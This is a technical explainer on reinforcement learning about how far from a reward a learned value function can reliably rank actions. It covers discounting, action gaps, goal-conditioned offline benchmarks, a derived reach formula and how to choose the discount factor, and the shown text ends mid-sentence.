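# How far from the reward a learned value can guide an agent

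## How a value is meant to lead an agent to a distant reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from numerical rewards. At every time step the agent observes its current state, chooses an action and moves to another state, sometimes receiving a reward. In many tasks the reward comes late. A simulated robot in a maze may receive nothing until it reaches the exit, thousands of motor commands after the start, so it has no immediate evidence that any single command was a good one.

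The standard method is to learn a value for each state, which estimates the reward still to come from there. An agent with correct values can reach a distant reward by comparing only the neighbouring states and moving to the one with the highest value. In theory this works from any distance, but agents guided by learned values often take wrong steps when the reward is far away, and researchers have offered more than one explanation.

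### A corridor with one reward

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five states, A to E from left to right. It can step left or right in each state, and a step left from A leaves it in A. Reaching E gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other states give no reward.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from A to E gets a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.656, while one that takes six steps gets 0.9⁶, about 0.531. Discounting therefore favors shorter routes. It also limits how far ahead rewards count for much. The usual rule of thumb for this limit, called the effective horizon, is 1/(1−γ), which gives 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

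The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. In the corridor the best policy always steps right, so under that policy a state d steps from the reward has the value $\gamma^d$. An action value, written Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Stepping right from C leads to D, so its action value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Stepping left leads to B, so its action value is 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656. The advantage of an action is its action value minus the value of the state. From C, the advantage is 0 for stepping right and about −0.154 for stepping left.

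That 0.154 is also the action gap at C, which *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) defines as the difference in value between the best action and the second best. In the middle of the corridor, the gap equals $\gamma^d(1-\gamma^2)$. At C it is nearly twice the 0.081 difference in value between C and B, because a wrong step adds two steps to the path, the wrong one and the one that undoes it.

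From here on, "value gradient" means the difference in value between neighbouring states, which is 0.081 in this example. In deep learning, the term can also mean a derivative with respect to a network's weights, which training uses to adjust them. People describe both as vanishing, so they are easy to confuse, but a network whose weight derivatives have not vanished can still output almost the same value at B and C.

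### How the values get there

The agent has to learn these numbers from experience. It could wait for each episode to end and average the returns it saw from each state, which is the Monte Carlo approach. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. After a step from s to s′ it moves the value of s some way towards a target made of the observed reward and the value currently estimated for s′:

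$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here α is a step size between 0 and 1, and the term in brackets is the TD error. For E, where the episode ends, the target is just the reward of 1. Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping.

Suppose all values start at zero, the agent keeps walking from A to E, and α = 1. Each sweep updates every state once, using the values from the previous sweep.

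| Sweeps done | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The influence of the reward moves back one state per sweep, so the value at A does not reflect it until the fifth sweep. A corridor a thousand steps long would need about a thousand sweeps. Updating the states in reverse order, starting with E, would fill in the whole table in one sweep, but methods that train a network on randomly drawn transitions can't use that order. The n-step return partly remedies this by adding up n observed rewards before relying on an estimated value, which moves the influence back n states at a time. In either case, the value at A depends on a chain of earlier estimates, and errors can accumulate along it.

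### Why a very small value can still be a correct one

After the fifth sweep the values satisfy the Bellman equation, so the value of each state equals its reward plus γ times the value of its best neighbour. An agent that always moves to the best neighbour collects the reward of its current state and arrives in a state whose discounted value equals the rest of the original value. The same holds at every step, so the agent has collected the full optimal return by the end of the episode. It needs to look only one step ahead, because the value of the neighbouring state already includes the discounted rewards that come after it.

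This argument holds at any distance. With γ = 0.9, a state 500 steps from the reward has a value of about 10⁻²³, and the gap between stepping right and stepping left is about a fifth of that. The gap is still positive, so exact arithmetic picks the step to the right. The decay follows from the definition of the return, and a value that didn't decay would be wrong. The claim that discounting "destroys" the signal from a distant reward is about the size of the signal relative to the error in the estimates.

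The size of the signal also depends on how one writes the reward. The corridor above pays +1 at the goal. Much of the literature instead charges −1 for every step until the goal and 0 once there. The value at distance d is then

$$V(d) = -\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}$$

which for γ = 0.9 gives 0, −1, −1.9, −2.71 and −3.439 going from E back to A, and levels off at −10 in a very long corridor. This is the earlier value shifted down by 1 and stretched by a factor of 1/(1−γ). It ranks the states identically, and its differences shrink with distance at the same rate, though each is ten times as large. The conventions do part ways when γ = 1. Charging for steps then gives a value of −d, a steady slope all the way out, whereas paying +1 at the goal gives a value of 1 in every state and no reason to move in either direction.

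### What changes when the value is an estimate

A table with one cell per state works for a corridor. For joint angles or camera images, a neural network has to estimate the value from a limited sample of states. The network uses the same weights for every state, so a correction at one state also shifts the estimates at others, including states with no data.

An error in the learned values misleads the agent only if it changes which neighbouring state looks better. If a network overestimates the whole corridor by 0.5, the agent still walks straight to E, because the error cancels when the agent compares two neighbours. If the estimate is only 0.1 too low at D and 0.1 too high at B, an agent in C turns left. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the values can direct the agent. That depends on how large the error in the comparison is relative to the true gap between the neighbours'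 values.

Bellemare and colleagues show how small the gap between two actions' values can be, using an agent that is offered cake at every step. Eating gives a reward of 1 but has an even chance of putting the agent in a permanently bad state, while abstaining gives no reward. They set the numbers so that abstaining is better by a small amount ε. An estimate that is off by ε can then produce the worst policy, eating every time. The gap is so small because the action value of eating assumes that the agent eats once and then acts optimally. An agent with a faulty estimate repeats the mistake, so its total loss is larger than the gap.

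Their harder case is a simulated bicycle that has to reach a goal a kilometre away. Each time step lasts a hundredth of a second, so a successful ride takes 50,000 steps or more. They stored the values on a coarse grid, where each cell covered a range of π/5 in the bicycle's angle to the goal. A single step typically changed that angle by less than π/1000, so the bicycle could turn for some 200 steps without leaving a cell. With the ordinary Bellman update, the early policies made the bicycle circle the goal forever.

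Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, a paper on reaching distant goals, make the same point about bad steps: far from the goal a wrong move costs little because the next move can correct it, and a small estimation error is enough to hide the difference. They work the problem out for a corridor much like this one, with −1 per step and γ = 1. The value gradient there is exactly 1 at every distance, so discounting can't be to blame for anything that goes wrong. They assume that the error in each state is random, independent of the error next door, and proportional to the value itself with a standard deviation of σ. The probability of stepping the wrong way at distance T is then

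$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sigma\sqrt{T^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For σ = 0.1 this comes to about 8% at ten steps and 44% at a hundred, which is close to tossing a coin.

The example assumes that errors are independent across states and proportional to the value. Independence overstates the problem, since a network's errors at adjacent states tend to be similar and partly cancel when the two values are compared. The effect of proportionality depends on the reward convention. With +1 at the goal and γ below 1, the error would shrink along with the gap between adjacent values, so the probability of a wrong step would be the same at every distance. Park and colleagues report that noise generally grew with distance in their experiments, which used the −1 convention. The example therefore shows that a value can fail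 at long range without discounting if errors grow with distance, but not how often real failures happen this way.

### Values for any goal, learned from recordings

Most of the recent evidence comes from agents that must reach many goals. A goal-conditioned value V(s,g) takes the goal g as an input and scores how close state s is to it. In the corridor, the same network would output both V(A,C) and V(A,E). The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea of one agent with many goals to Kaelbling in 1993. A later system, Horde, kept a separate value function for each goal. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues replaced these with a single network that could generalise to goals it had not been trained on.

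Such a network needs examples of success, and an agent that rarely reaches its goal produces few. Suppose the agent sets out for E, wanders between A and C, and stops in C. Under the −1 convention, every step of that episode looks equally bad, and *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the agent as learning nothing from it. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed storing the episode a second time as if the goal had been C all along, which turns it into an example of success. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not where those actions lead.

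Relabelling requires an off-policy learning method, one that can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose, because an agent aiming for C would have acted differently. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two further assumptions in the hindsight method: a binary reward for each goal, and a known function that maps each state to the one goal it achieves. A goal taken from later in the same recording can be no further away than the recording is long. For more distant goals, the value has to come from joining separate recordings through bootstrapping and the network's generalisation.

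Offline reinforcement learning makes this harder because the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and never acts during training. Park and colleagues note in the HIQL paper that a mistaken value goes uncorrected, because the agent can't try the action that the value favours and see what happens.

### OGBench

Much of the evidence on how far from the reward a learned value can guide an agent comes from one benchmark for this offline, goal-conditioned setting. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides 85 datasets across eight types of simulated environment, along with reference implementations of six learning methods. The datasets contain no rewards. Each task has five test goals, and a method's score is its average success rate over them.

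| Environment | What the agent does | Steps needed for the longest task (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | moves a point through a maze | 600 |
| AntMaze | walks a four-legged robot through a maze | 1,000 |
| HumanoidMaze | walks a humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom through a maze | 3,000 |
| AntSoccer | dribbles a ball with the four-legged robot | 1,000 |
| Cube | rearranges one to four blocks with a robot arm | 400 |
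| Scene | operates a drawer, a window and button locks | 400 |
| Puzzle | presses buttons to solve a "Lights Out" grid | 800 |
| Powderworld | draws a picture with simulated materials | 100 |

The mazes come in medium, large and giant sizes, with three kinds of recorded data: "navigate" data from a noisy expert that travels between random goals, "stitch" data made up of trips of at most four maze cells, and "explore" data from near-random movement. With the stitch data, a task may require chaining up to eight trips. GCIVL, one of the reference methods, trains a goal-conditioned value by TD learning and derives its policy directly from that value. On the navigate data for AntMaze, its success rate falls from 72% in the medium maze to 16% in the large one and 0% in the giant one. For the humanoid, the rates are 24%, 2% and 0%.

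Those numbers are what we would expect if values became less reliable with distance, but they don't isolate the effect of distance, since a bigger maze also has more places for the data to cover and more ways to get lost. Poor coverage alone can make a method fail. When Park and colleagues removed the random noise from the expert's actions in the simplest block-moving task, success dropped from 99% to 6%, though the goal was no farther away. They also deliberately chose hard tasks, aiming for at least one of each type on which the best existing method succeeded only 20 to 30% of the time. The benchmark is still in use, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) reports all its experiments on the benchmark's variants for ordinary offline learning, which have one fixed goal.

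In *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested learned values more directly. They collected near-optimal paths of 250 to 2,000 steps in four long OGBench tasks and compared a learned value with the correct one along each path to check for order consistency, which means that values rise along an optimal path to the goal. Near the goal, the learned value closely matched the correct one. Beyond a certain distance, it often failed to rise, even between states 25 steps apart for the four-legged robot and 100 steps apart for the humanoid. They attribute this to training targets that get noisier as the horizon grows.

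Along each of those paths, the learned value stopped being a usable guide at some distance from the reward. That distance is the value's reach, the farthest from the reward that it still ranks actions correctly. It is roughly where the value gradient falls below the estimation error.

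## Calculating the reach of a discounted value

Simple algebra gives that distance for a straight corridor. The decay formulas are standard, but the reach formula and the numbers calculated from it below are derived from them here, not taken from the literature.

### How the difference between neighbours decays

With a reward of +1 at the goal, a state d steps away has the value $\gamma^d$ and the state behind it has $\gamma^{d+1}$. The value gradient is therefore

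$$V(d)-V(d+1)=\gamma^d(1-\gamma)$$

Each extra step away from a reward multiplies its discounted value by γ. For γ = 0.99, the value halves about every 69 steps and falls to a tenth about every 229. After 100 steps, which is one effective horizon, 37% remains, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is close to 1/e. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) concludes from the same figure that discounting restricts an agent's behaviour to roughly a multiple of the effective horizon. The paper doesn't specify the multiple, which varies a lot.

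With −1 per step, the value is $-(1-\gamma^d)/(1-\gamma)$ and the difference between neighbours is

$$V(d)-V(d+1)=\frac{\gamma^d-\gamma^{d+1}}{1-\gamma}=\gamma^d$$

At 100 steps with γ = 0.99, the difference in value between adjacent steps is 0.366, against 0.00366 under the other convention. However, the network also has to cover a range of values a hundred times as wide, from −100 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Dividing each difference by the span of its values gives $\gamma^d(1-\gamma)$ in both cases, so changing the reward convention gains nothing if the network's error grows in proportion to the span.

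The equivalence breaks down in computer arithmetic. Near −100, adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000076 apart, and with γ = 0.99 the difference between the values of neighbouring states falls below that at roughly 1,170 steps. Beyond that distance, even a perfect network could give two neighbours the same value. The +1 convention avoids this because floating-point numbers are much closer together near zero.

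### The reach for a given error

Let ε be the estimation error as a share of the span. Setting the value gradient equal to ε and solving for the distance gives the reach:

$$d=\frac{\ln\big(\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)\big)}{\ln\gamma}$$

Suppose a critic is trained with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, and its values are typically off by 0.1. Those values span a range of 100, so ε = 0.1/100 = 0.001 and the reach is 229 steps. The table gives the reach for other combinations, rounded down to whole steps.

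| γ | Effective horizon | Gradient next to the goal (share of span) | Reach, ε = 0.01 | Reach, ε = 0.001 | Reach, ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 21 | 43 | 65 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 | 31 | 76 | 121 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | none | 229 | 458 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 0.005 | none | 321 | 780 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.003 | none | 365 | 1,132 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.001 | none | none | 2,301 |

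In the column for ε = 0.001, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the reach five times as long, and raising it to 0.997 adds another 136 steps, but at 0.999 the reach is zero. A higher γ makes the gradient decay more slowly with distance, but it also makes the gradient smaller next to the goal, where it equals 1−γ. With γ = 0.999, the goal is worth 1 and the state next to it 0.999, so the largest difference between neighboring states is 0.001, which is no bigger than the error.

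The effective horizon is therefore a poor guide to reach. For this error, the reach is more than four effective horizons at γ = 0.9, a little over two at 0.99, about one at 0.997 and zero at 0.999.

### Does the error really grow with the span?

The collapse in reach at high γ depends on the assumption that the critic's error grows in proportion to the span of values. Under the −1 convention, the raw difference in value between neighboring states is $\gamma^d$, which increases with γ. If the critic in the example stayed within 0.1 of the truth after a change from γ = 0.99 to 0.999, its error would be a ten-thousandth of the new span, and its reach would rise to 2,301 steps instead of falling to zero.

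Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen (2018), in *On Value Function Representation of Long Horizon Problems*, give a theoretical reason to worry about high γ. They consider environments with non-negative rewards in which the agent can get from any state to any other. If D is the largest number of steps such a trip needs, and $V_{max}$ is the highest value of any state, then no action gap can exceed

$$(1-\gamma^{D+1})\,V_{max}$$

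Even after the worst action, the agent can reach the best state within D steps, so the action delays it by at most D+1 steps. If $V_{max}$ stays bounded, as it does with a single reward of 1 at the end, the value lost to that delay shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, and so does every action gap in the environment. For D = 100 and γ = 0.9999, the largest gap is at most about 0.01.

Lehnert and colleagues also trained networks of two sizes on a task in which an agent collects pieces of fruit, worth +1 each, on a 5 × 5 grid. The training targets were the exact values of all 1,386,375 possible states, so no errors could build up through bootstrapping. The agent then moved to whichever neighbouring cell had the highest predicted value. It still performed poorly at both low and high γ, and the smaller network got worse much faster from γ = 0.8 upwards. Lehnert and colleagues attribute the poor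 performance at low γ to values that fade too quickly, and at high γ to shrinking gaps between values, but they acknowledge that a loss function that is hard to optimise could explain both.

That experiment supports the general form of the calculation, but not the exact rule that error is a fixed share of 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.999, the values in a 300-step corridor cover only about 26% of that span. If the error were instead a fixed share of the range the values actually cover, γ = 0.999 would do better at the far end than 0.997, and γ = 1 would do best, with neighbouring states differing by 1/300 of that range. The full span matters when the training data contain states from which the goal is extremely far away or unreachable, because their values lie near the bottom of the span. This is common in goal-conditioned training. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*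 (Opryshko, Quan et al., 2025) reports that HIQL and GCIQL, two standard offline methods, draw 30% of their training goals at random from the whole dataset.

### The discount factor that suits a given distance

If the error is a fixed share of the full span, each distance has a best discount factor. The derivative of $\gamma^d(1-\gamma)$ with respect to γ is

$$d\,\gamma^{d-1}-(d+1)\,\gamma^d=\gamma^{d-1}\big(d-(d+1)\gamma\big)$$

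which is zero at

$$\gamma=\frac{d}{d+1}$$

This choice makes the effective horizon d+1 steps, one step more than the distance d to the reward. γ is about 0.990 for a reward 100 steps away and about 0.999 for one 1,000 steps away.

Substituting that γ back in, the gradient at distance d comes to roughly 1/(e·d) of the span. It falls below ε when d exceeds about

$$\frac{1}{e\,\varepsilon}$$

and no choice of γ can push the reach further. For ε = 0.001 the ceiling is 367 steps, at γ ≈ 0.9973, so the 365 steps in the table are nearly the best available. For ε = 0.01 it is 36 steps, and for ε = 0.0001 it is 3,678.

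The ceiling determines how accurate the learned value must be for a task of a given length. The error would have to stay below 0.037% of the span for the 1,000-step tasks in AntMaze, and below 0.012% for the 3,000-step tasks in HumanoidMaze. These limits assume the best γ for each length. With γ = 0.99, the gradient at 1,000 steps is about 0.00004% of the span, some 850 times smaller than with the best γ.

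Setting γ too low weakens the gradient far more than setting it too high. An effective horizon ten times longer than the distance to the reward leaves about a quarter of the best possible gradient, while one ten times shorter leaves about a thousandth, because exponential decay dominates. A γ chosen for a distant reward also works at shorter distances, since the gradient grows towards the goal, although a lower γ would make it steeper there.

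Reducing the error extends the reach more when γ can also be adjusted. With γ fixed at 0.99, halving the error adds only 69 steps, because the reach depends on the logarithm of the error. Halving the error doubles the maximum reach if γ can change too.

Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar result by treating several steps as one while leaving γ unchanged. In their analysis, the best number of steps to merge puts the goal about one effective horizon away. They also measured how well differences in trained values correlate with true progress towards the goal. In PointMaze, the correlation for an ordinary one-step value falls to about zero as the goal gets farther away, while values that merge more steps stay correlated at greater distances. This agrees with the formula, but merging steps also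 leaves fewer successive estimates in which errors can accumulate, so the comparison can't show that discounting alone is responsible for the difference.

### Without discounting

If γ = 1 and each step gives a reward of −1, the value changes by 1 per step at any distance from the goal, so the reach would be unlimited with a constant error smaller than 1.

The error may not be constant, however. In the example that Park and colleagues worked out for this case, it is proportional to the distance. If a value of −d is typically off by σd, the signal-to-noise ratio of the comparison is about

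$$\frac{1}{\sigma d}$$

and the reach is about 1/σ steps. An error of 1% gives a reach of about 100 steps, although nothing has discounted the reward. (If the two neighbours' errors are independent, the noise in their difference is √2 times larger and the reach correspondingly shorter.) This is still a far gentler decline than discounting produces under a fixed error. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps costs a factor of 10 here, while the gradient for γ = 0.99 shrinks by a factor of about 8,500.

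The error isn't always proportional, either. Suppose the noise comes from random rewards that the agent picks up along the way, independent from step to step. Their variances add, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the distance and the signal-to-noise ratio falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$. Hung and colleagues studied this kind of noise in the policy gradient, the estimated direction in which to adjust a policy, which differs from the value gradient. Their agent first had to find a coloured square in a small maze, then spent 30 seconds collecting apples, and finally had to choose the matching square from four. When the apples were worth nothing, agents with γ close enough to 1 learned the task. When the number of apples was random and each was worth a point, an agent with γ = 0.998 learned more slowly, and with enough variance in the apple rewards it failed completely. Their analysis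 for γ = 1 explains why, because the variance of the intermediate rewards appears directly in the denominator of the signal-to-noise ratio.

Without a discount, the values also have no lower bound. If the agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches the goal, a state from which it never reaches the goal has a value of −1/(1−γ) when γ is below 1, and minus infinity when γ equals 1. The network then has no fixed range of values to learn from a dataset with many pairs of states and goals in which the goal is unreachable.

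### Testing the other assumptions

The reach formula uses the same ε at every state. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) report a relevant experiment on a chain of 50 states with a terminal state at each end. They estimated values from features that each covered between one and five neighbouring states. The features could represent the correct values exactly, but the learned policy still failed below some discount factor, and this threshold was higher for wider features. With one feature per state, learning worked for every γ.

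Van Seijen and colleagues tested whether small action gaps were the cause by multiplying all rewards by 100. This made every gap 100 times larger, but the threshold didn't change. They then added 100 to all values, which made each gap tiny relative to the value itself, and again little changed. They concluded that the size of the gaps was not the problem and proposed that the cause was how much the gaps differ across states.

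Neither change should matter if the gap's share of the span is what counts, because neither alters that share. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against an absolute threshold than against the reach formula. The paper's own explanation is also close to the formula's assumption. It suggests that training on squared error tends to even out the error across states, while the gaps differ by orders of magnitude, so an error that is harmless near the goal does serious harm far from it. The paper calls for further experiments to confirm this. If training could make the error shrink along with the gap, the limit would move outwards, which is the idea behind the paper's method of learning the logarithm of the value.

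The formula also ignores the errors that neighbouring states share. These cancel when the states are compared, which lengthens the reach. If each value has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors at neighbouring states have a correlation of ρ, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. A correlation of 0.99 makes this ten times smaller than with independent errors. At γ = 0.99, that adds 229 steps to the reach, and it raises the ceiling tenfold. Putting a critic's average error into the formula therefore tends to underestimate its reach. The error in comparisons between neighbours is the right number to use, but it is harder to measure.

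Turning a value back into a distance gives a partial check on trained networks. Opryshko and colleagues invert the two formulas for this purpose:

$$\hat d=\log_\gamma V\qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat d=\log_\gamma\big(1+(1-\gamma)V\big)$$

The first formula is for a reward of +1 at the goal, and the second is for a reward of −1 per step. At the reach, an error of ε shifts the estimated distance by about one step. With γ = 0.99, at 229 steps beyond the reach, the same error shifts the estimate by about ten steps. A little farther out, the value is so close to its floor that the estimate becomes meaningless.

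Trained values show something similar. The estimated distance from state a to state c should not exceed the estimated distance from a to b plus that from b to c. Opryshko and colleagues checked this on a million random triples of states at a time in two giant mazes. With HIQL and GCIQL, 0.2% to 5.6% of the triples broke the rule, by an average of about 575 to 588 steps. Among triples of nearby states, violations were more common, at 8 to 13%, but averaged only 1 to 3 steps. Values with only small inconsistencies at short range can therefore have very large ones at long range. The check doesn't show whether discounting caused the error, and a value that passes it can still be poor. QRL, a method that learns a distance directly, had almost no violations but succeeded in only 2% of attempts on one of the two mazes.

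The corridor calculation also assumes that the agent can undo a wrong step. Lehnert and colleagues give a counterexample with three states, where one action from the middle state earns the reward, the other earns nothing, and both end the episode. The gap between the two actions' values equals the reward for any γ. If a wrong step in the corridor also ended the episode without reward, the gap at distance d would be $\gamma^d$ of the span, without the factor 1−γ that makes the value flat near the goal. For ε = 0.001, the agent could tell the right step from the wrong one up to 687 steps away with γ = 0.99, and up to about 6,900 with γ = 0.999. In such a task, a higher γ always helps. Many real tasks include both reversible and irreversible mistakes, so an agent may reliably avoid the irreversible ones at a distance where it can no longer tell which way to go.

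The maximum reach is a number of steps, and the designer usually chooses how long each step lasts. With ε = 0.001, 367 steps cover about 37 seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second, but less than 4 seconds for one that acts a hundred times a second. Raising γ to keep the horizon the same in seconds doesn't help, because each step then makes a tenth as much progress and the difference in value between neighbouring states is about a tenth as large. Bellemare and colleagues name video games, real-time markets and robots as systems where this makes the action gap especially important. For a value to guide their bicycle through all 50,000 steps, even at the best γ, the error would have to stay below about 0.0007% of the span. If the agent held each action for a tenth of a second instead of a hundredth, the same ride would take 5,000 steps and the error could be ten times as large.

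## Choosing the discount factor

Besides reach, the discount factor γ affects which behaviour is optimal, whether a network can learn it, and how much data the estimates need. The γ that gives the longest reach therefore isn't always the best one for the task.

### Does γ change which behaviour is best?

In the corridor, stepping right is optimal for every γ between 0 and 1, as is the shortest path in any task with a single goal, no other rewards and no chance events. When there are several rewards, γ determines which trades are worth making. Suppose an agent can accept a reward of −1 now to get a reward of 10 that arrives 200 steps later. The trade is worth making only if γ²⁰⁰ is greater than 0.1, which requires a γ above about 0.9885. An agent with γ = 0.98 will turn it down, even if its values are perfectly accurate.

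Designers often care about the undiscounted score within a time limit and use γ only to aid learning. Van Seijen and colleagues measured how much an agent loses by optimising the discounted return instead. They used three small tasks in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, and its score is the total reward over 12 steps.

In one task, the agent has to accept a small penalty to reach a large reward, and high discount factors (γ) do best. Another task has a large object and a small one. With a high γ, the optimal policy goes for the large object first and runs out of time to get both, whereas a low γ leads it to take the small one first, which is the shorter route and lets it collect both. In the last task, wind pushes the agent left 40% of the time, and the agent must choose between a risky path past a bad object and a long detour. An intermediate γ does best there, but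 no γ gives the highest possible score, because the right choice depends on how many steps remain and the discounted objective doesn't include the time limit.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. An agent with γ = 0.99 acts as if the episode had a 1% chance of ending at every step. γ therefore affects which risks the agent takes. Suppose a safe route to the goal takes 20 steps, while a 10-step route has a 20% chance of permanent failure. The safe route has the higher value only if γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.8, so γ must be above about 0.978. Below that, the agent prefers the risky route because discounting over ten extra steps lowers the value more than the 20% chance of failure does.

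Discounting can also favour short outputs. In *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025), an agent builds formulas for predicting stock returns. It learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps with the help of a critic. Of the five discount factors tested, from 0.5 to 1, γ = 1 worked best. The paper attributes this to lower discount factors biasing the agent towards shorter formulas.

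*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) cites a 1962 result by Blackwell that every environment with finitely many states and actions has a threshold above which any γ leads to a policy with the best possible long-run average reward. Raising γ further can't improve that average, but the designer rarely knows the threshold in advance.

### Can a network learn that behaviour?

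Van Seijen and colleagues isolated the effect of the discount factor γ on learning with a 50-state chain in which going left in every state is optimal at any γ. Only the two ends give rewards, and each action has some probability of moving the agent the wrong way. Training swept over every state and action, so poor exploration couldn't explain a failure. A policy scored 1 if it went left everywhere and 0 otherwise. With features that covered several states, learning still failed below a threshold γ, even after 100,000 sweeps.

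Van Seijen and colleagues ruled out the size of the gaps as the cause and blamed how much the gaps differ from one state to another. They measured this with the standard deviation of the gap's base-10 logarithm. In a 50-state corridor with one reward, the largest gap is about 1.6 times the smallest at γ = 0.99, about 175 times at 0.9, and more than 10¹⁴ times at 0.5.

The error that hid the small gaps probably came from unfinished training rather than a shortage of data about distant states, since the features could represent the correct values and every state received the same number of updates. Training has to be more precise where the gaps are small.

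Logarithmic Q-learning is their attempt to do that. Ordinary Q-learning moves the value of an action towards the reward plus γ times the highest action value in the next state. The logarithmic version trains the network to output a transformed value instead:

$$f(x)=c\,\ln(x+\gamma^k)+d$$

To form a training target, the method converts the next state's output back to an ordinary value, discounts it, adds the reward, and applies f to the result. The constant c scales the outputs and d sets their starting level. Without the $\gamma^k$ term, a value of $\gamma^n$ would become n·ln γ, which falls by the same amount with every step away from the reward. The term keeps the logarithm finite when a value is zero, but it also flattens the curve beyond about k steps. The table shows the differences between neighbouring states for γ = 0.96, k = 100 and c = 1.

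| Steps from the reward | Ordinary value gradient | Gradient after the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 0.0052 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.00067 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 0.000011 | 0.00066 |

Taking the logarithm of an ordinary value after training would not correct a network that wrongly ranks B above D, because logarithms preserve order. Training in log space changes how much each error counts. An error of 0.01 in the output means an error of about 1% in the value, whether the reward is five steps away or fifty, so relative errors count as much in the small values far from the reward as in the large values near it.

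The reach calculation suggests how much this mapping could extend the reach. Up to about k steps from the reward, the mapped value changes almost linearly with distance, by roughly 1/k of its range per step. If the network's error stayed the same share of the range as before, the longest possible reach would rise from 1/(e·ε) to around 1/ε, or from 367 steps to about 1,000 for ε = 0.001. Whether the error would stay the same share is an open question.

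Averaging logarithms also introduces a bias when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads equally often to a state worth 1 and a state worth 0.01. The action's true value is 0.505, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.1, so the agent would prefer an action with a guaranteed value of 0.2. Van Seijen and colleagues reduce this bias by updating in two stages. They first move the ordinary value a small part of the way towards the target, then move the network's output part of the way towards the logarithm of the result. The logarithm is almost straight over such a short interval, so little bias remains. With this correction, the method performed well on the 50-state chain at every γ.

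A negative number has no logarithm, so the method learns positive and negative rewards separately, with an output for each, and acts on the difference. Adding a constant to make every value positive doesn't equalize the gaps between them. The method is of limited use for agents that receive −1 per step, because far from the goal the size of their values levels off at 1/(1−γ). The logarithm levels off too, so the mapping as published would leave distant states just as hard to tell apart.

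Van Seijen and colleagues also tested the idea on 55 Atari games by modifying the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard agent that learns action values with a neural network. In tuning runs on six games, DQN did best with γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, and the logarithmic version did best with γ = 0.96, a horizon of 25. They report strong results at 0.96 but weaker ones at much lower values, and they suspect that more than one effect was involved. The tuning runs used an earlier version without the correction for random outcomes. The Atari results are good evidence that logarithmic training makes a lower γ usable, but they don't establish that it can guide an agent through a task of a thousand steps.

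### What does a longer horizon cost?

Giving distant rewards more weight makes the return more random. If every step adds an independent random reward with variance v, the undiscounted return over 2,000 steps has a variance of 2,000v. With γ = 0.99, the variance is only about 50v, because discounting shrinks the later terms. A critic with a high γ therefore needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

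A high discount factor can make an agent overfit. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) study an agent that estimates a model of its environment from data and finds the best policy for that model with discount factor γ. They score that policy in the real environment with a fixed discount factor, $\gamma_{eval}$. They show that as γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on how the environment behaves. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the same policy is optimal however the environment behaves (barring ties). With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies could be optimal once γ is high enough. When more policies could be optimal, the agent has more chances to pick one that looks good only because of errors in its model.

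With probability at least 1−δ, the loss compared with the truly optimal policy is at most

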